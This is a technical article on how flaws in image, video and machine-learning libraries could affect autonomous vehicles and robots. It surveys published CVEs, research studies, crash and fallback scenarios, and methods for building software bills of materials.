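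NeMo had a related problem with code bundled with models. Some models on Hugging Face include Python files, and the setting `trust_remote_code` controls whether they run. The setting is normally off, but Cherny found that several of NeMo's import functions always turned it on. This flaw is tracked separately as CVE-2025-33236.

None of the three libraries is specifically for vehicles or robots, but the pattern is probably more widespread. In October 2025 Unit 42 identified over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way. Using Hydra is not itself a flaw, so the figure is only a count of libraries worth checking.

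### The 2023 review of YOLOv7

Trail of Bits found an earlier example in software much closer to robotics. In 2023, the firm reviewed the code of YOLOv7, then a recent version of YOLO, a family of fast object detectors popular in robots and vehicles. The review found five high-severity problems, and five of the issues it identified could each have let an attacker run code.

The most notable flaw was in how YOLOv7 handled the files that describe the network's structure. These files are in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, and YOLOv7 passed parts of them to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Developers often download such files from other people's websites together with the weights. YOLOv7 also used pickle for its models and datasets, and it had no automated tests.

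Trail of Bits also found a problem in how YOLOv7 converted its model for deployment. YOLOv7 used PyTorch's tracing function, which runs the model once on an example input and records the operations. If the model performs different operations for different inputs, the recording keeps only those performed for the example. Trail of Bits generated an input for which the original and traced models gave different outputs. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a model that behaves well until someone traces it. Testing the converted model is the sensible precaution, since that is the one the robot will run.

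Trail of Bits was concerned that companies had put code from YOLOv7, an academic project, into products. It stressed that it wasn't criticising the researchers for writing research code. The firm tried several times to reach the maintainers between May and July 2023 and got no reply, so the problems were still unfixed when it published its review in November. The review covers YOLOv7 as it was then, and newer detectors need their own.

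### How one bad shape can end a program

Even if a model comes from a trusted source and loads safely, its operations can fail. A simple example is CVE-2023-25661, a flaw in TensorFlow's Convolution3DTranspose, which enlarges three-dimensional data such as a scanned volume or a stack of video frames. Its input has five dimensions, one for the number of items, three for the size of the volume, and one for the number of channels.

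GitLab's *CVE-2023-25661* (2023) reproduces TensorFlow's description of a test with a one-layer model. The model worked on a volume of 32 by 32 by 32, but the whole program crashed when one of the three sizes was zero. A tensor with a zero in its shape is legal and contains no numbers, but some of the layer's code assumed there would always be at least one.

TensorFlow's C++ code has two common ways to deal with a broken assumption. An operation can return an error, which a Python program can catch, perhaps skipping the frame. Or it can use an internal check, written `CHECK` in the code, that ends the process immediately if a condition is false. Programmers use such checks for things that should never happen, reasoning that stopping is better than continuing with corrupted data. That reasoning holds as long as outsiders cannot make the condition false. In this case they could, and the Python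 code around the operation could not catch the failure.

If one process reads the camera, runs the detector and tracks the detected objects, the failed operation stops all three. GitLab gives the flaw a medium score of 6.5 because it doesn't let anyone steal data or run code. But the score measures technical severity and doesn't account for what the program was controlling.

TensorFlow 2.11.1 and 2.12.0 contain the fix, which took one change in TensorFlow and another in Keras, the library that provides the layer.

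### Whether a camera could supply such a shape

An attacker must be able to provide input to the operation, according to Debian's *CVE-2023-25661*. That is easy on a cloud service that accepts tensors from its customers, but harder through a vehicle's camera. Autoware's camera detector first scales every image to a fixed size, which nothing held in front of the lens can change. An attacker therefore normally can't use the camera to supply the necessary input to a network that takes whole frames of a fixed size.

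Some shapes do depend on the scene. A detector may output a list of objects, which has zero rows when the road is empty. If a program crops each detected object from the image and sends it to a second network, a box at the edge of the frame could round to a width of zero. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can return a different number of points on every sweep. A program may also mishandle the empty image that OpenCV returns when it cannot read a file. These are the first places for developers to check when they want to know whether a shape flaw matters to them.

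Ordinary footage can also trigger a flaw if a program processes enough of it together. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* describes an integer overflow that occurs when the number of frames times height, width and channels reaches 2³¹, or 2,147,483,648. A Full HD frame with three colour channels has 1920 × 1080 × 3 = 6,220,800 values, so 345 frames stay just below the limit and 346 exceed it. At 20 frames a second, that is about 17 seconds of video. A detector that handles one frame at a time would never reach the limit, but a tool that processes recordings of driving might.

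Other flaws depend more on the shape of the model than on the input. GitLab's list includes one in TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for small devices. The code for a 3D transposed convolution moved through memory by the number of input channels instead of the number of output channels. If the two differed, the operation returned a wrong result and could also overflow its buffer. The model's designer chooses both numbers, so any camera frame could trigger the flaw in a model where they differ. Ordinary testing might reveal the wrong results, but only if the team tested the same version of the operation that the device uses.

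An attacker can exploit many of the other flaws in the list only by setting an operation's parameters, for example by choosing a negative window size. In a finished robot, those parameters come from the model file or the developers' code. Several of the listed flaws are in operations with "Grad" in their names, which calculate gradients for training. A robot that only runs its network normally doesn't use these operations. A long list of TensorFlow flaws can therefore contain few that matter to a particular robot.

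### What two surveys of past flaws found

Two research groups have tried to measure which mistakes are most common. Both searched the code histories of machine-learning libraries for keywords such as "overflow" and "crash", then read the results and classified them by hand.

*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,049 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe up to 10 January 2023, drawn from a search and official CVE records. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues) starts with 5,609 code changes in seven libraries, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and NumPy, up to 1 September 2021, and narrows them to 683.

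These counts cover what the researchers judged to be vulnerabilities. Lai and colleagues had only 443 CVE records, and Shiri Harzevili and colleagues had 36, so most of the cases never received a CVE number. Some look more like ordinary bugs. For example, Lai and colleagues include a Keras change that prevents a division by zero when the program normalises data. The totals also don't show which libraries are safer. TensorFlow accounts for 2,154 of the 3,049 cases, but it was the only one of the five projects that maintained its own security advisories. It had 407 CVE records at the time, while PyTorch had one.

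Missing checks on shapes and parameters are common in both surveys. In the larger one, the three most common types of flaw were failures to check an operation's parameters (9.65%), a tensor's number of dimensions (8.34%) and a tensor's size (5.90%), which together make up almost a quarter of all cases. Lai and colleagues also report that unchecked parameters and tensor properties account for 96.98% of the flaws they considered specific to deep learning, a category that excludes ordinary memory errors in the same libraries.

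Shiri Harzevili and colleagues attribute 31.4% of their cases to mistakes with data types, a category that includes unchecked tensors, and 30.4% to mistakes with memory. Their tables list 112 cases of poor memory management, such as forgetting to release memory, and 73 of unchecked tensors and arrays, although they call the latter the most frequent single root cause. Over half of the 112 are in NumPy. Their claim does hold for TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two libraries that matter most here.

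About 30% of the 683 flaws used up memory or other resources, 46% crashed the program in some way, and 22% produced unexpected results. Unexpected results may be the most worrying for a vehicle, because a program that stops is easier to notice than one that continues with wrong numbers.

The most common fix in the smaller survey, at 22.6%, was adding the missing check, and half of those checks were for tensor or array properties. The surveys report different repair sizes. In an earlier version of their study, covering five libraries, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2022) classed 73.9% of repairs as "micro" or "small", although their size definitions overlap. Lai and colleagues found repairs spread evenly from under 10 changed lines to over 1,000. They also found that the descriptions of many fixes mentioned only the symptom, which makes it harder for a reviewer to judge whether the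 fix removes the cause.

A later rewrite of the code can also remove a check. The 2022 version of the smaller survey tested whether TensorFlow's developers would notice. The researchers used a tool that made over 3,000 small changes to TensorFlow 2.7, such as deleting a check on a tensor's shape, and ran the project's own tests after each one. About 1,200 passed every test, and TensorFlow's security team confirmed that the tests did not cover them.

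## Tracing the path from outside data to the machine's behaviour

A flaw in a decoder or a tensor operation endangers a vehicle only if outside data can reach the faulty code and the resulting fault can affect steering, braking or flight. Developers can check both conditions by tracing data through the system from every point where it enters.

### Mapping the entry points

*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ways into a modern car: wireless connections, the infotainment system, over-the-air updates, physical ports such as USB, and components from suppliers. Tracing a library flaw requires finer detail, because a single wireless connection can carry map images, video and model files, each read by a different library. The table below therefore has one row for each kind of data. Its entries are typical,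 and a team would replace them with the exact libraries and user accounts in its own machine.

| Data | Who controls it | Code that typically reads it | Privileges of that code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw camera frames | people in view control the scene; the camera and its driver set the size and format | camera driver, then OpenCV or GPU code | the driver usually has full control of the computer; the rest needs only the camera and GPU |
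| Compressed video | the camera, or anyone who can send data over its link | FFmpeg, libjpeg-turbo or a hardware decoder | those of the perception or remote-viewing process |
| Map tiles | the map supplier, or anyone who can alter its server or the download | libpng or libtiff for images; other readers for road and point-cloud data | those of the localisation or planning process |
| Model updates | the developer, and whoever supplied the original model | TensorRT's ONNX reader, or PyTorch | those of the perception process; the update installer often has root privileges |
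| Diagnostic files | the vehicle, or anyone who has taken control of it | log readers, OpenCV, FFmpeg | those of the engineer who opens the file |
| Infotainment media | passengers, app makers, paired phones | audio, video and image decoders | those of the media player, which may share a computer or network with driving functions |
| Files on training and simulation servers | publishers of datasets and models, and anyone who can upload | Pillow, OpenCV, PyTorch, TensorFlow | those of a server account that can often change models before they ship |

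The same library can appear in several rows with very different consequences. A robot may need no decoder on its live camera path but still use libpng to read map tiles. A team that checked only the camera path would wrongly conclude that a libpng flaw cannot affect its robot.

The rows for diagnostic files and servers are easy to overlook because the faulty code runs outside the vehicle. Vehicles send diagnostic files to the company, so someone who controls a single vehicle could plant a malformed recording in its logs and wait for an engineer to open it. Someone who takes control of a training server may be able to alter a model that the company later installs in every vehicle.

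### What a scene can control

Someone standing in front of a camera can influence the brightness and colour of every pixel, but usually not the numbers that a decoder uses to calculate memory sizes. The width, height and pixel format are fixed between the camera and its driver before the first frame arrives, and they stay the same whatever is in view. A printout of a malicious image file held up to the camera would produce an ordinary frame of the usual size.

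Pixel values alone can fool a neural network. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for the European Union by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, describes an attack in which black tape slightly lengthened the middle line of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the limit as 85. This was an adversarial example, so it didn't require a flaw in any library.

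Outsiders most clearly control more than pixels when they can get between the camera and the computer. If a camera sends compressed video over a network, anyone who can send data on that network may be able to write the headers too. So may someone who replaces the camera with another device. A developer who replays recorded files through the perception software also introduces headers that no camera in the vehicle wrote.

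A scene can also affect sizes indirectly. A detailed scene compresses to more bytes than a blank wall, so a program that reserves a fixed amount of memory for each compressed frame needs to check that the frame fits. A robot that reads QR codes turns pixels back into text, and whoever prints the code chooses that text and, within limits, its length.

The number of detected objects is another size that depends on an image's pixels. Dede and colleagues made a calculated change to a digital image with two traffic signs, and a detector then reported more than 100 signs with high confidence. They did not alter the street itself, and they were studying the model, so no memory error was involved. But if later code had room for only 50 signs and did not check the count, the same image could cause a memory error.

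### When the perception process crashes

An operating system gives each running program, or process, its own memory, which other processes normally cannot read or write. If the image decoder and the planner run in separate processes, a memory error in the decoder can crash the decoder without stopping the planner. *AVGuardian*, an older study of Apollo and Autoware by Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues, describes driving software built this way, with modules in separate processes that exchange messages.

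Developers sometimes give up part of this isolation for speed. ROS 2 lets them load several nodes into one process to avoid copying large images between nodes. A crash in any of those nodes then ends all of them, and a stray write in one can corrupt another's data. An architecture diagram with a box for each node doesn't show which nodes share a process, so the entry-point map should record it.

An experiment by Sahoo, Mukwaya and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Virtualized Security Framework for CAVs*, shows the first part of such a chain. They ran Autoware with a traffic simulator and tested a C++ node that combines point clouds from several lidar sensors. The node copied incoming data without checking its length, so when they sent it too much, the data overwrote the function's return address and crashed the program. They used a deliberately vulnerable test program,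 so the result is not evidence that released versions of Autoware have the same flaw. They also assumed that the attacker could already publish lidar messages, which a stranger at the roadside normally cannot do.

How much a crash matters depends on how fast the machine is moving and how long the process takes to restart. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), its perception process crashes, and the process takes 2 seconds to start again and produce its first detections. Suppose also that the car holds its speed and has no other source of detections. It then covers

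30 m/s × 2 s = 60 metres

without learning about anything new on the road. At 20 frames a second, it misses 40 frames.

Two seconds is plausible, though real times vary. Hong and colleagues measured launch times of about 1.58 seconds for Apollo's modules on a server, which would correspond to 47 metres of travel. A process that must also load a large neural network onto a GPU could take longer. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would cover only 3 metres in 2 seconds.

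Over those 60 metres, the car's planner may still have the last list of obstacles and can estimate where they have moved, and a separate radar system may still be able to brake. But the car lacks information about anything that has just appeared, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

### Watchdogs and fallback stops

A watchdog is a timer or a small separate program that checks for a regular signal from the process it monitors. If the signal doesn't arrive in time, the watchdog can restart the process, tell the rest of the system to stop relying on the process's last output, or both. It should run where the same fault cannot affect it, ideally on a different processor, because a watchdog inside the crashed process would stop with it.

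A fallback is whatever the machine does in the meantime. A warehouse robot can usually stop, while a drone may hover or land if its position sensors still work. The choice is harder for a car on a motorway, because stopping in a live lane is dangerous and pulling over requires the perception software that has just failed. A driver-assistance system can hand control back to the driver, but the driver needs time to respond.

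In the same example, a fallback can shorten the stopping distance. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road, it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If an obstacle appears when perception crashes and the car holds its speed until perception returns, it stops after 60 + 75 = 135 metres. If a watchdog detects the lost output after 0.2 seconds (four missed frames) and starts braking at once, the car stops after 6 + 75 = 81 metres.

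The fallback hardly shortens the distance the car covers without detections, which is still about 50 metres, but the car is already slowing down when its perception returns. However, every false alarm from the watchdog also causes hard braking, so a designer might choose gentler braking at first.

Restarting a crashed process works only if the cause of the crash has gone away. If the cause was a damaged map tile on the vehicle's disk, the process will probably read the tile again and crash again. A watchdog therefore needs to count restarts and switch to the fallback after a few, and the software should set aside the file it was reading when it crashed.

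### Wrong output and excess message permissions

A watchdog that checks only for a regular signal cannot detect wrong output. If a stray write changes a distance or erases a detected object, the process may keep publishing messages on time. The planner then acts on bad data, and nothing in the system reports a failure.

Hong and colleagues demonstrated an especially simple case. They assumed an attacker already had full control of one Apollo module, a component of the lidar driver that corrects the point cloud for the vehicle's movement. Each message from this component includes the cloud's width and height. When the researchers set the height to zero, the perception software found no points to process and therefore no obstacles. They kept this up for about 5 seconds in Apollo's simulator, using recorded sensor data, and the simulated car drove into the vehicle ahead.

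The component had no reason to change the height. It copied the value from an earlier message, but its permission to publish the message also let it write anything in that field. The researchers called this overprivilege and built a tool, AVGuardian, to look for two forms of it. A publisher is overprivileged if it can change a field that it only needs to copy, and a subscriber is overprivileged if it receives a field that it never uses.

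The tool found 581 cases in Apollo 5.0, with 61 of the first kind (out of 203 published fields) and 520 of the second (out of 749 received fields). The researchers judged only nine of the cases they identified to be important for security or privacy. In one, the driver for satellite positioning received the car's vehicle identification number, which it did not need and which a thief could misuse. Another would let a compromised module shift an obstacle's apparent position into the next lane.

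The Autoware findings are less systematic, consisting of examples from four components. One of these forwards steering, accelerator and brake commands and could also have altered them. The results for both projects describe old versions. Apollo's developers confirmed at the time that the attacks were valid under the researchers' assumptions. They said the permissions were probably so broad because Apollo used one generous message format to make outside contributions easier.

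Ordinary message permissions, such as those in ROS 2's optional security features, determine which programs can publish or receive a given type of message. They would stop a media player from publishing lidar data, including in the attack that Sahoo and colleagues simulated, if it came from there. The lidar driver could still publish a false height, because it must be allowed to publish lidar data.

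Hong and colleagues changed the ROS message layer to control individual fields, blanking any that a receiver did not need. The original source also signed values that later modules should only copy, adding a timestamp to make it harder for an attacker to reuse an old value. These changes increased the average delay from a position estimate to a control command from 110 to 118 milliseconds. At 30 metres per second, a vehicle travels about 24 centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds.

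Signing cannot protect values that a compromised module is itself responsible for calculating. A compromised detector can still publish an empty list of obstacles, because the detector is the only source of that list. The planner therefore needs plausibility checks, such as comparing the camera's objects with the radar's. In the lidar case, a very basic check for a point cloud with zero height would have been enough, since according to the researchers this normally occurs only if the sensor is broken.

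### From one subsystem to another

If a flaw allows code execution, the attacker can do whatever the faulty process has permission to do. An attacker who takes over a decoder that can only receive bytes and return pixels can do little more than return false pixels, but one who takes over a decoder running with root privileges and access to the CAN bus could control the vehicle. The map of entry points therefore needs a column for privileges. Developers sometimes limit the damage by running a risky decoder in a sandbox, a process with almost no permissions.

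Manufacturers also separate whole subsystems. Simon and colleagues describe three common layouts for infotainment and driver assistance. The first puts them on separate computers. The second adds containers, which restrict the files and devices a program can see. The third puts both on one powerful computer and relies on virtual machines or containers to keep them apart. Sharing a computer saves weight and money, but a single flaw in the separating software can open a path from the music player to the driving functions.

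Even separate computers are usually connected in some way, and an attacker can use that connection to get from one to another. The best-known example is the attack on a 2014 Jeep Cherokee described in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015). The researchers entered through the head unit, the computer behind the radio and touchscreen, which had a service that accepted commands over the mobile network. They used this service to run their own code. The attack did not involve an image library.

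That gave them access to the radio, the air conditioning and the car's location, but not the brakes. The head unit's main chip could not send messages on the CAN bus directly. A second chip did that, and the researchers had to replace its software with a modified version before they could reach the rest of the car. The second chip should have protected the car from the main chip, but it accepted new software from it. A check that the software came from the manufacturer could have stopped them.

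Other parts of the car also limited the researchers. Most control units ignored diagnostic commands above roughly 5 to 10 mph, so the researchers could disable the brakes only at low speed. When they tried to trigger the automatic braking with false messages, the brake controller detected the conflict with the real ones and switched off collision prevention. This was safer than braking on a false command, as a Toyota they had tested earlier could do, but it also let an attacker disable a safety feature by causing a conflict.

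NHTSA (2015), the US road safety regulator, lists 1.4 million vehicles in the resulting recall. The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) warned that Chrysler, Dodge and Ram models might also be vulnerable because they used the same family of head units.

Valasek and Miller recount that in 2011 researchers from two American universities took control of a car's computers in three ways, one of which was through the code that reads audio files in the radio. From there they could send messages that affected the car's physical systems. A flaw in an image decoder on a similar head unit could in principle give an attacker the same access.

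### Flaw counts and one attack on three systems

The operating system also affects how far an attacker gets. Simon and colleagues built a set of scanning tools, VERA, to count known flaws in systems for vehicles and robots. VERA excludes from the count flaws in packages that an attacker probably couldn't use in a car, such as compilers and most command-line tools. The table shows the counts before and after this step.

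| System | Before filtering | After filtering | Rated critical after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse S-CORE | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Ubuntu 20.04 and 22.04 (each) | 22 | 13 | 1 |
| VxWorks 7 | 77 | 33 | 1 |
| VxWorks 7 with ROS 2 | 100 | 51 | 1 |
| QNX Neutrino | 100 | 56 | 1 |
| Zephyr | 193 | 91 | 1 |
| AutoSD | 321 | 129 | 2 |
| Android Automotive (SDK 34) | 160 | 159 | 11 |
| TeslaOS | 280 | 243 | 1 |
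| ROS 2 | 331 | 281 | 28 |
| Android (SDK 32) | 634 | 627 | 53 |
| Android (SDK 30) | 757 | 749 | 71 |
| Automotive Grade Linux | 1,217 | 1,203 | 40 |

"TeslaOS" here means the code Tesla publishes for its infotainment system, which does not include the company's driving software. AutoSD is the public project behind Red Hat's operating system for vehicles.

The table does not rank the systems by safety, since the researchers used different scanners for Android and Automotive Grade Linux than for the other systems, and open projects with many users tend to have more reported flaws because more people look for them. The VxWorks and QNX images they tested were built on Ubuntu, so some of the flaws in those rows probably belong to Ubuntu packages that a finished car would not contain. Comparing the two VxWorks rows is more informative, and shows that adding ROS 2 raised the filtered count from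 33 to 51.

The researchers also tried attacking three of the systems through SOME/IP, a protocol that programs in a car use to find and call each other's services. The attack falsely announced that a service had shut down. On AutoSD and TeslaOS, the attacked program disconnected from the real service. On Android Automotive the attack failed, possibly because that system randomises the port numbers that programs use to communicate. Android Automotive had more known flaws than AutoSD, so one would not have predicted this result from the counts.

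All of this took place in containers on one computer, with the attacker already on the same internal network. Real vehicles have different hardware, settings and defences, any of which could change the result. In a separate risk assessment, the researchers considered a malicious infotainment app that sends false messages to a car's engine or transmission controls. They rated the possible harm to safety as severe and the feasibility as low, partly because getting the app to send those messages could take an expert up to six months.

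### Evidence of real accidents

The evidence for harm from library flaws comes from experiments. Hong and colleagues, Sahoo and colleagues and Simon and colleagues all worked with simulators or containers, and none describes a road or flight accident caused by a flaw in an image or machine-learning library. The Jeep attack worked on a real car, but researchers carried it out. Fiat Chrysler said at the time of the recall that it knew of no injuries, accidents or complaints related to the flaw, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability*.

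Dede and colleagues likewise wrote in 2021 that attacks on the AI in autonomous vehicles had been limited to theory and controlled experiments. Their statement is now several years old and mainly concerns attacks on models.

None of these works was designed to search accident records, so they cannot show that no such accident has happened. Such an accident could also be hard to recognise. A perception process that crashed and restarted within 2 seconds might leave only a line in a log, and a corrupted detection looks much like an ordinary mistake by the neural network. To identify the cause, investigators would need the vehicle's crash logs, the exact library versions it was running and, ideally, the input the process was reading when it failed.

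## Listing the components that a system contains

Developers need to know where their robot contains libpng, the common PNG library, to tell whether a flaw in it affects the robot. Suppose the robot has four copies. One is a package of its Linux system. The team compiled a second into OpenCV from the copy in OpenCV's source tree. A third came inside a Python package for handling images, and a fourth is part of a camera library from the chip maker. The Linux package manager lists only the first, so a team that updates only that package leaves three old copies in place.

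Developers keep track of such copies with an SBOM, or software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. A typical entry gives a component's name, version and supplier, often with a checksum that identifies the exact file. A tool can produce the list from the source code, the build or the finished software image, and each method misses some of the four copies.

### From source manifests

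A manifest is a file where developers list the libraries their project needs, such as `requirements.txt` for Python or `package.json` for JavaScript. An SBOM tool can read manifests in seconds without compiling anything. However, many manifests name only the direct dependencies and allow a range of versions. A lock file, which the package manager writes after choosing versions, lists the exact versions and usually the transitive dependencies too, so it is the better input for an SBOM tool.

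This method works poorly for C and C++, which have no package manager that most projects use. The robot project's manifest doesn't list the copy of libpng in OpenCV's source tree, or a library that the team expects Linux to provide. The resulting list of components can also be too long, because manifests often include testing and documentation tools that are never installed on the robot.

A manifest that gives version ranges also does not show exactly which versions a build contains. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, rebuilt old releases of Autoware, Apollo and Microsoft's simulator AirSim. They warn that if a project does not specify an exact version of a library, the build may install one that came out after the release. Two builds of the same release can therefore contain different versions of a library even though their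 manifests are identical.

### From the build

A tool that runs during the build can record what the compiler and package manager used. The build is the best time to detect *static linking*, in which the build copies a library's compiled code into the program. The library has no file of its own on the robot, so `ldd` does not show it. A detailed build record would show that the team compiled libpng into OpenCV. It would also show libraries such as Eigen, a C++ mathematics library that consists entirely of source code for other programs to include.

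Yocto, a set of tools for building custom Linux systems, uses "recipes" that describe where each component's source comes from and how to compile it. According to Simon and colleagues, Yocto's built-in checker, cve-check, uses these recipes to look for known flaws during the build. They say that downloading and compiling for source-level analysis can take up to several hours, while a scanner that reads a list of installed packages takes minutes.

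A build record covers only what happens during the build. If the build downloads a ready-made Python package or copies in a supplier's compiled file, the record lists that item's name but not its contents. It also leaves out anything the company adds later, such as the base system or a map viewer. A customer who buys a finished robot usually cannot repeat the build.

### From the finished image

The third method is to examine the image, the complete set of files that the manufacturer installs on the machine. The image includes whatever the company actually shipped, and a customer or outside researcher can also use this method if they can obtain and unpack the image.

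Scanners such as Grype and Trivy normally read the package database that systems like Ubuntu keep. Simon and colleagues found that this does not work by default for Android or for systems made with Yocto, because their finished system images do not preserve a standard package database. For these systems they used CVE Binary Tool, which searches compiled files for text that identifies known libraries and their versions. This matching is slow and produces both false positives and false negatives. For example, a program that uses libpng commonly contains the version number of the libpng it was compiled against, but the robot may load a different version when the program runs.

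Source and binary scans can give very different results for the same system. For Automotive Grade Linux, an open platform that carmakers use mostly for infotainment, a source scan with cve-check reported 580 known flaws and a binary scan with CVE Binary Tool reported 751. The merged list had 1,217 before the researchers removed irrelevant packages, so at most 114 flaws were on both lists. For Android Automotive, a source scan found 115 and the binary scan 46, and the merged list had 160, so at most one flaw was on both. Some of the difference may come from false matches, but a team that ran only one of the scans would have missed most of what the other reported.

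The table shows how each method deals with the four copies of libpng.

| Where libpng is | Source manifests | Build record | Finished image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux system package | usually missing | listed if the build covers the whole system | listed if the image has a package database |
| compiled into OpenCV | missing | listed if the tool records compiled files | found only by searching inside files |
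| inside a Python package | only the package's name | only the package's name | a separate file, often with an altered name |
| inside the chip maker's library | missing | at best, that library's name | found only by searching inside files |

### Libraries inside other libraries

Python packages with compiled code usually come as "wheels", archives that are ready to install. A wheel has to work on many versions of Linux, so its makers often put the necessary C libraries inside it. On Linux, Pillow's wheel has a folder with its own JPEG, PNG, TIFF and WebP libraries, and the packaging tool adds random-looking characters to each file name to prevent clashes. An SBOM tool that reads only Python's records will list Pillow but none of these libraries. PEP 770, a Python packaging standard from 2025, gives wheels a place to store their own SBOMs, but older wheels do not have them.

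An SBOM can also list a component under a different name from the one in the vulnerability record. The most common Python package of OpenCV is `opencv-python`, and its version 4.11.0.86 contains OpenCV 4.11.0, one of the two releases affected by CVE-2025-53644, the uninitialized-pointer flaw. A search of the SBOM for the exact name and version in the CVE record could miss this package.

Vendored copies can be nested several levels deep. FreeImage, an older library that opens many image formats, has copies of the libraries for JPEG, PNG, TIFF, JPEG 2000 and OpenEXR in its source tree, so an inventory that lists only "FreeImage" would leave out at least five other decoders. In Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025), David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also runs the security company Mayhem, says that Audi cars up to at least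 2024 shipped with software that has well-known flaws, citing FreeImage as an example. This is one expert's statement, and it does not establish that an attacker could reach the library in those cars.

### Closed software from chip makers

Chip makers supply much of the software closest to the hardware, such as camera drivers, video decoders and GPU libraries. They often deliver it only as compiled files, so the robot's developers cannot read the software's manifests or repeat its build. Simon and colleagues list NVIDIA's DRIVE OS among the systems that many carmakers, including Volvo, Toyota and BYD, use for driver assistance, but mark it as unavailable for scanning, along with INTEGRITY, PikeOS and others. Their flaw counts therefore leave out several of the systems closest to the driving functions.

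In *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, Basu analysed 180 publicly reported flaws in the software for automotive systems-on-chip, which combine a processor, GPU and other circuits on one chip. The flaws affected 56 software modules, and fixes for some critical modules took a long time to arrive.

A buyer's best option is a contract that requires an SBOM for every release, covering the open-source code inside the compiled files. Licence notices are a useful cross-check. Many open-source licences require a product's maker to credit the library, so a supplier's notices may list libpng even if its SBOM does not. The notices often leave out the version, however.

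### The scans of Apollo, openpilot and Autoware

Haque and colleagues scanned the public source code of three driving systems, first with Semgrep, a code-analysis tool that can also check dependencies. They then used Microsoft's sbom-tool to generate an SBOM for each project and Grype to compare each SBOM with databases of known flaws.

| Project | Dependencies Semgrep scanned | Semgrep findings | sbom-tool and Grype findings |
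|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1,515 | 91 | 84 |
| openpilot | 314 | 1 | 3 |
| Autoware Core | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second method listed 1,532 components for Apollo, close to Semgrep's 1,515, and the two sets of findings had the same number of medium-severity and low-severity entries. This agreement may not show that the lists are complete, because both tools probably read the same lock files and would then have the same gaps. The figure of 84 may count some libraries more than once, since the published selection has three entries for a package called json5, one for each version in Apollo.

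The severe examples that Haque and colleagues name are JavaScript packages. They label ejs, json5 and loader-utils as packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry. The ejs package fills in templates for web pages, json5 reads a relaxed form of the JSON data format, and loader-utils helps webpack, a tool that prepares JavaScript for browsers. A fourth example, tar-fs, packs and unpacks archives. Semgrep traced it to line 10,516 of a file laid out like a lock file from Yarn, a JavaScript package manager.

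Haque and colleagues do not say where Apollo uses these packages. The most likely place is Dreamview, Apollo's browser-based interface, since Cheng and colleagues describe JavaScript as the language for front ends in such projects. Some of the packages may not run in the vehicle at all. Webpack does its work when developers build the interface, so loader-utils would normally run on their computers. Anyone with a copy of Apollo's source code can look for the files that mention a package:

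```sh
git grep -l "loader-utils" -- '*package.json' '*yarn.lock'
```

The folder names in the result show which part of Apollo depends on `loader-utils`. Running `yarn why loader-utils` in that folder shows which other package requires it.

A flaw in Dreamview can still matter, because operators use it to start and stop Apollo's modules as well as to watch the car's data. But none of the named packages decodes camera images or runs a neural network. About three quarters of Apollo's code is C++, according to Cheng and colleagues, and the examples give no information about its C++ libraries. The three openpilot findings also have little to do with driving. They concern yajl-ruby and rake, two packages for Ruby, a language with no obvious role in a driving system written in C++ and Python.

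### Why Autoware's zero is not evidence of safety

Semgrep flagged no dependencies in Autoware Core, but it also counted none there, so no rate can be calculated. By comparison, it flagged 91 of 1,515 dependencies in Apollo (6%) and 1 of 314 in openpilot (0.3%). Haque and colleagues suggest that Autoware Core's clean result may reflect a smaller, more contained codebase or up-to-date dependencies. The count of zero points to a simpler explanation, which is that Semgrep had no dependencies to check.

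Autoware Core does have dependencies. The same study analysed 605 C and C++ files in it, and Autoware needs the ROS 2 libraries to run. ROS projects declare their dependencies in `package.xml` files, and their build tools install many of them as Linux packages, so a scanner that looks for Python or JavaScript lock files would find none. Much of Autoware's perception software is also in a separate repository, Autoware Universe. To get a meaningful result, the researchers would have had to scan an installed copy of Autoware with its Linux packages.

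Haque and colleagues acknowledge that automated tools give false positives and miss flaws, and that their results cover only particular versions. They scanned only source repositories, so even the figures for Apollo do not describe the contents of a working vehicle.

### 827 vulnerable libraries in 20 projects

Basu also led a larger study with Staron, Almgren, Horkoff and Berger, which *Software Quality Journal* published in September 2026. One part examined 413 automotive software vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024. External applications, such as phone apps, websites and cloud services, accounted for the largest share at 36.2%, according to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*. Nearly 45% of the vulnerabilities were rated high and another 16% critical, according to New Atlas' *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*.

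In the part of CHIP that is closer to making an inventory, the researchers ran five scanning tools on 20 open-source projects and identified 827 vulnerable libraries. That is about 41 per project, or more if the total counts shared libraries only once. As CHIP notes, some of the projects are used only to develop automotive software, so part of the total may never reach a car.

The two totals come from separate searches, and neither is a count of hacked vehicles. Market Business News reports that the researchers acknowledge limits in their choice of projects, their scanning tools and their manual classification. The 20 projects may not represent the industry. According to Sözcü, only 17 automotive flaws from the period were in the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws. The study is still good evidence that vulnerable libraries are common in this kind of source code, but it cannot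 show how many of them a particular car contains.

### Warnings that came and went with library versions

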